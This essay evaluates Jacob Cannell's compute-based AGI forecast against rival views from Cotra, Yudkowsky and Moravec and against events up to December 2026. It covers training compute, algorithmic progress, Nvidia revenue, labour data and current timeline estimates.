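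A commenter on their essay replied that these figures would make AI's existing successes very hard to explain. If the figures were right, matching the human visual cortex should take millions of times more compute than anyone had ever used, yet networks already equalled people on a range of visual tasks. GPT-3 should behave like a brain with about a thousand neurons. Networks with a few hundred thousand units should do worse than a roundworm, but they could control a robot about as well as an insect controls its body.

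The two authors denied believing this about GPT-3. They said AI was already far better than people at some tasks, and that the first AGIs would be expensive and uneven but would then improve. They also allowed that AGI might need much less computation than a brain, and gave an 80% chance that its requirement is within four orders of magnitude of the brain's, above or below. That range includes Cannell's 1e16 FLOP per second.

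Under this answer, their high estimate of the brain's computation could still be correct, but it would be a weak guide to how much AI needs. If a network can match the visual cortex with a millionth of its computation, the brain's total is of little use in predicting when AGI will arrive. The commenter's examples are therefore a reason not to use the high estimate in a forecast, even if it is correct.

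Cannell's number is closer to the middle of the published range. In *Brain Efficiency* he discusses a report by Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, whose central estimate is about 1e15 FLOP per second. Over 1e9 seconds, that comes to 1e24 FLOP, a tenth of Cannell's total. Cannell finds the central estimate reasonable but thinks Carlsmith gave too much probability to very high and very low values.

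### Whether brains have better algorithms

Cannell argues that the human brain has no special architecture by comparing people with other animals. But even if our brains are ordinary primate brains, they could learn in a way that engineers haven't reproduced. A network could then use as much computation as a brain and still be much less capable.

Byrnes believes something like this. He agrees with Cannell that the cortex and the structures connected to it form a general learning system. In 2021 he wrote the essay that defended the lifetime anchor against Cotra. But in the contest thread he wrote that this system does something fundamentally different from today's deep learning, which adjusts connection strengths in small steps that reduce error. He said the difference affects how many processors human-level AI will need, and how soon and how suddenly it will arrive. He declined to say what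 the difference is because he thought the information could be dangerous. Readers therefore can't check his argument, so it adds little beyond the opinion of someone who has studied the question closely.

His view doesn't necessarily imply a later date for AGI. If the brain's method is much better than deep learning and someone discovers it, existing hardware might already be enough, and AGI could arrive abruptly. If nobody discovers it, more compute might not make up for the missing method.

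Cannell replied that the operations in current networks can in principle build any circuit, so what matters is what engineers build with them and how efficiently it runs. He also expects some approaches to outperform GPT-style models, and thinks there is still more to learn from the brain. As he did under the 2022 post, he accepts that there is a software gap and expects it to close. He predicted that hardware would reach the brain's level first and software would catch up "a bit later".

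Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* contains a rough measure of the gap. He extrapolates from how GPT models improve with size that matching people would take a model with slightly more than 1e14 parameters and 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person encounters, which he puts at about 1e10. At six operations per parameter per word, the training run would take 6e27 to 6e28 FLOP, which is 600 to 6,000 times the 1e25 in his forecast.

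Cannell expected engineers to reduce the data requirement by choosing better text and by training on images and other senses, as a child does. He also says that people could train a brain-sized model for about $1 million, but only if they knew "the remaining secrets of the brain". His forecast of AGI at around 1e25 relies on engineers finding most of those secrets, or substitutes for them, by the time they have the hardware. If they found none, then by his numbers the necessary training run would come five or six years later, assuming compute grows fourfold each year.

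Cannell still saw a gap some years later. In a comment about why AI agents do well at short tasks and worse at long ones, he wrote that language models get several orders of magnitude more experience than a person, nearly all of it on short tasks. He attributed this to learning algorithms that use data inefficiently.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Moravec's forecast

Yudkowsky rejects forecasting AGI from the brain's computation. In a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he argues that the brain's total shows only how much computation one evolved design uses. Engineers, he says, will arrive at a different design, and how much computation they need depends on how much they understand. He points out that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast AGI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts.

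Cannell thinks computation is different because it predicts how capable existing brains and networks are. That would be a good answer if he had measured how well it does so. Yudkowsky's objection also doesn't support late dates, because engineers could find a design that needs much less computation than a brain.

Cannell and Yudkowsky both cite the roboticist Hans Moravec. Cannell calls his model an upgrade of Moravec's and says Moravec's 1988 book, *Mind Children*, predicted AGI around 2028. Yudkowsky gives the date as 2010 and treats the forecast as a failure. Both dates have a basis in the book, but they refer to different machines. Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need 10 trillion operations a second. He projected that a $10 million supercomputer would reach this speed before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

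The hardware came early, with the fastest supercomputers passing 10 trillion operations a second by 2002 and a $700 graphics card doing so in 2017. Yudkowsky's point is that AGI didn't arrive with either.

Cannell's formula explains part of the failure, because it counts training time as well as speed. A machine that matches the brain's speed needs 30 years to do a human lifetime of computation, so a supercomputer that started training in 2010 would finish in 2040. But at Moravec's speed, a lifetime is only 1e22 operations, and GPT-3 used 30 times that in 2020 without becoming AGI. Either Moravec's figure for the brain was too low, as Cannell's numbers imply, or the machines lacked the right software, as Yudkowsky would say.

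## The forecasts against events up to December 2026

The computing power that Moravec and Cannell each associated with AGI arrived without it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2e25 FLOP to train GPT-4, twice Cannell's figure for a human. OpenAI finished that training in August 2022, two months before Cannell posted, and released the model in March 2023. Cannell expected the first projects to enter the human range in 2026, when his window for human-level AI opens, but by Epoch AI's estimate GPT-4 was already in that range when he posted.

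Training runs have kept growing since. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than thirty models above 1e25 FLOP, and it estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released that July, used about 5e26. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, guesses that Anthropic's next big run will use about 1.5e27, or 150 times the human figure.

Cannell expected many models of this size to fall short of AGI. But if each had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of all thirty failing would be only about 4%. The attempts aren't independent, so thirty failures are less surprising than that, but they still suggest that 1e25 FLOP was too little with the methods of the time. Cannell's own extrapolation in *Brain Efficiency* also implied this, since it put the requirement for GPT-style models 600 to 6,000 times higher.

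The post and the comments under it contain several other forecasts that can now be checked.

| Forecast | Expected date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised systems with human-level vision or language | 2024, give or take three years | On time |
| First training runs in the human range | About 2026 | Early, in 2022 |
| A 1e25 FLOP run for a few tens of millions of dollars | Once Nvidia's H100 chip was in use | Roughly right |
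| Nvidia data-centre revenue of $300 billion a year | About 2028 | About two years early |
| World output at twice its 2022 level | About 2028 | Far behind |
| AGI | 75% chance by 2032 | Open |
| AGI before driverless cars are common | None given | Open |

### Chips, revenue and driverless cars

The H100 was about to go on sale when Cannell wrote. He credited it with a peak of 3.6e15 low-precision operations a second, so at full speed one chip would need

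1e25 / 3.6e15 ≈ 2.8e9 seconds ≈ 88 years

Chips never train at their peak speed, so Cannell allowed up to 1,000 chip-years, which assumes they run at about 9% of peak. At a rental price of $2 an hour, 1,000 chip-years cost $17.5 million, in line with his "few tens of millions". The nearest public comparison is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Willison (2025) quotes a note saying that, according to Anthropic, the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars and used less than 1e26 FLOP. Its exact compute isn't public, so this comparison only shows that Cannell had the right order of magnitude.

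His revenue forecast came from a scenario in which AGI replaces half of the American workforce. He estimated this would take about 60 million top-end chips, each obsolete after two years, so Nvidia would have to sell 30 million a year, for $300 billion at $10,000 each. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was then about $10 billion a year and growing by 80% annually, a rate that would bring it to $300 billion by about 2028.

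Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, or about $430 billion at an annual rate. Revenue reached this level two years earlier than Cannell forecast, but AI has not replaced half the workforce. Companies have bought the chips for what they hope AI will earn as well as for what it can already do. Nvidia also charges far more than $10,000 for its best chips, so the revenue represents fewer chips than it would at that price. Cannell had called the match between his revenue and AGI dates a coincidence, so the revenue is weak evidence about AGI.

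In the comments, Cannell wrote that he would not be surprised to see AGI before driverless cars were common. By spring 2025, Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid driverless rides a week in a few American cities. Robotaxis are ordinary in those cities but rare in most other places. The remark is hard to judge because Cannell didn't define "common" and was only saying what wouldn't surprise him. One reason he gave for expecting robots to lag is that a robot has to carry its computer, and he estimated that the small processors that fit can move data only about as fast as a honey bee's brain.

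### Whether capability has followed training compute

The early arrival of the hardware would matter less if compute still tracked ability closely, but much of the recent evidence suggests that methods matter about as much as compute. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. He adds that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 1e26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Nesov points out that Kaplan says only "most", so the strongest models, Fable and Mythos, may have used more.

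Kaplan also compares models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it further. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored only 137, while o3 scored 149. The later models gained from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. This training also uses compute, which P includes. The scores therefore show that how developers use compute matters a great deal, but they don't prove that a model with less total compute outscored one with more.

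*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a given capability needs about a sixth as much compute twelve months later. According to Epoch AI, the researchers put models on a common capability scale, add data on their training compute, and estimate statistically how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from better software.

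Astral Codex Ten puts the growth of training compute at 3.6-fold a year, also from Epoch AI's data, but uses a lower figure, threefold, for algorithms. The two factors multiply, so each one's share of the total growth is its logarithm divided by the sum of both logarithms. Algorithms account for 58% of the growth if they improve sixfold a year and 46% if they improve threefold. Kaplan's word "dominated" may be right for Anthropic, but by these figures the split across the industry as a whole seems closer to even.

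Compute spent after training has also become important. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in capability growth to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared, which work through a problem at length before answering. Letting such a model reason for longer can improve its answer without changing its P.

Cannell can answer the evidence about algorithms by pointing out that his claim was about the best systems, and only for "sufficiently flexible and efficient" designs. On this view, better algorithms only bring a network closer to the ceiling that P sets. A model trained with just under 1e26 FLOP has nearly ten times the human figure, so even superhuman results in mathematics don't exceed the ceiling. This is a fair reading of the post, but it makes the date depend on how fast algorithms approach the ceiling, which he never estimated.

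Cannell could also answer that the better algorithms come from compute, since testing ideas requires so much of it. Kaplan partly agrees, calling compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. On this formula, a laboratory that doubles its research compute but keeps the same staff makes software progress about 37% faster.

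Some inventions also help little until researchers have enough compute to use them. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is one example. It replaced an older design called the LSTM. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments in which the switch cut the compute needed by a factor of 6 at 1e15 FLOP and 28 at 1e17. Extrapolating to the scale of the original 2017 Transformer gives a factor of about 91. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, writes that many other innovations behave this way. Growth in hardware therefore explains part of what researchers record as algorithmic progress.

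I think this is a good defence of compute in general but a poor one of P, because P measures a single training run, while laboratories spread the compute they use to find better methods over thousands of experiments. Forecasting from research compute would require a different model from Cannell's.

### Why the biological anchors forecast came out too late

Algorithmic progress also explains the error in Cotra's forecast. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective compares her assumptions, and those of a 2023 update by Tom Davidson, with what happened. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and on the price of computation, but they expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, when the actual rate was about 200%.

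Cotra relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard ones. She also assumed slower progress than the study found, reasoning that nobody could yet optimise directly for transformative AI. She wrote then that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

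In a rough calculation, the error makes a difference of about nine years. Cotra's medium-horizon estimate of 3e34 FLOP is eleven orders of magnitude above GPT-3's 3e23. Growth of 3.6-fold a year from 2020 would close that gap in about 20 years, and 10.7-fold growth would close it in fewer than 11. According to the retrospective, John Crox, who reviewed Davidson's version in 2025, got an AGI date of 2030 after correcting the growth rates.

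Cannell and the corrected model therefore give the same date, though their requirements differ by nine orders of magnitude. If AGI arrives around 2030, both forecasts will look right, and the date alone won't show which was better reasoned.

Progress so far suggests that the compute needed to match people lies between Cannell's estimate and Cotra's. If algorithms improve three- to sixfold a year, a 1e26 FLOP run in 2026 is worth between 7e28 and 5e30 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is more than the 6e27 to 6e28 Cannell thought GPT-style models would need, but less than even Cotra's short-horizon estimate of 1e31. The conversion is very rough, especially if the gains depend on scale. But it suggests that Cannell's early date depends a good deal on fast algorithmic progress, which he expected in general terms but left out of his calculation.

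### How near AGI is

The prize's definition of AGI covers any human job, and the best evidence that AI is close to meeting it comes from mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. In November 2026, AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous of these problems.

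Ordinary office research has proved harder for AI in some ways. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. None met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The models reused existing ideas, stopped at first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

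A mathematician can check a proof, and a model can practise on maths problems with known answers. It's much harder to say what makes a research report good, so developers have less to train on. This is close to Cotra's point about horizon length, but the difficulty here is at least partly the quality of the feedback, not only its delay.

The labour market shows no sign of a general replacement of workers. HRD America put US unemployment at 4.0% in November 2026. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune, or about one for every 800 American workers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported an unremarkable 2.1% rise in output per hour over a year. These figures can't settle the question, because employers take time to adopt new tools and the prize depends only on what programs can do, but they are consistent with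 Epoch AI's result.

Taken literally, the definition also covers plumbing and nursing. Cannell expected robots to lag behind, so AI could do every desk job and still not meet the definition.

Forecasters still disagree widely. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. It also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Cotra has moved far from her 2020 median of about 2050. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

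At the other end of the range is Ege Erdil, one of the winners of the contest on Cannell's physics. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. That implies less than an even chance by 2032, whereas Cannell gave 75%. Cannell's forecast was extreme in 2022, but it now falls between those of well-informed people.

### Economic growth and reluctance to build AGI

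Cannell compared his date with a model by the economist David Roodman, who fitted a curve to the growth of the world economy over human history. Growth on this curve keeps accelerating until output becomes infinite in about 2047. Cannell used the curve's figure for 2037, a world output of about $1 quadrillion, which is roughly 12 times the 2022 level. He argued that AGI could supply the necessary 20% annual growth by increasing the number of workers by 20% each year.

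Cannell reads Roodman's curve as predicting that world output will double between 2022 and 2028, which requires growth of about 12% a year. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year. Even in the United States, where data-centre construction is booming, Axios reported an annual growth rate of only 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Growth is so far below what the curve requires that Roodman's model no longer gives much support to the AGI date. The shortfall isn't strong evidence against the date either, because Cannell used the model only as a check.

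Cannell also thought companies might deliberately stop just short of AGI to avoid political, legal and ethical trouble, particularly if the public came to see the use of humanlike AI as a form of slavery. He expected this to delay AGI by years at most, because building it would eventually become so cheap and easy that no one could prevent it.

Companies have since pursued general systems openly, and they hesitate mostly over safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

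Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a stronger measure: limiting the share of compute that AI companies use to make models more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. Even with that delay, AGI could still arrive before Cannell's deadline of 2032.
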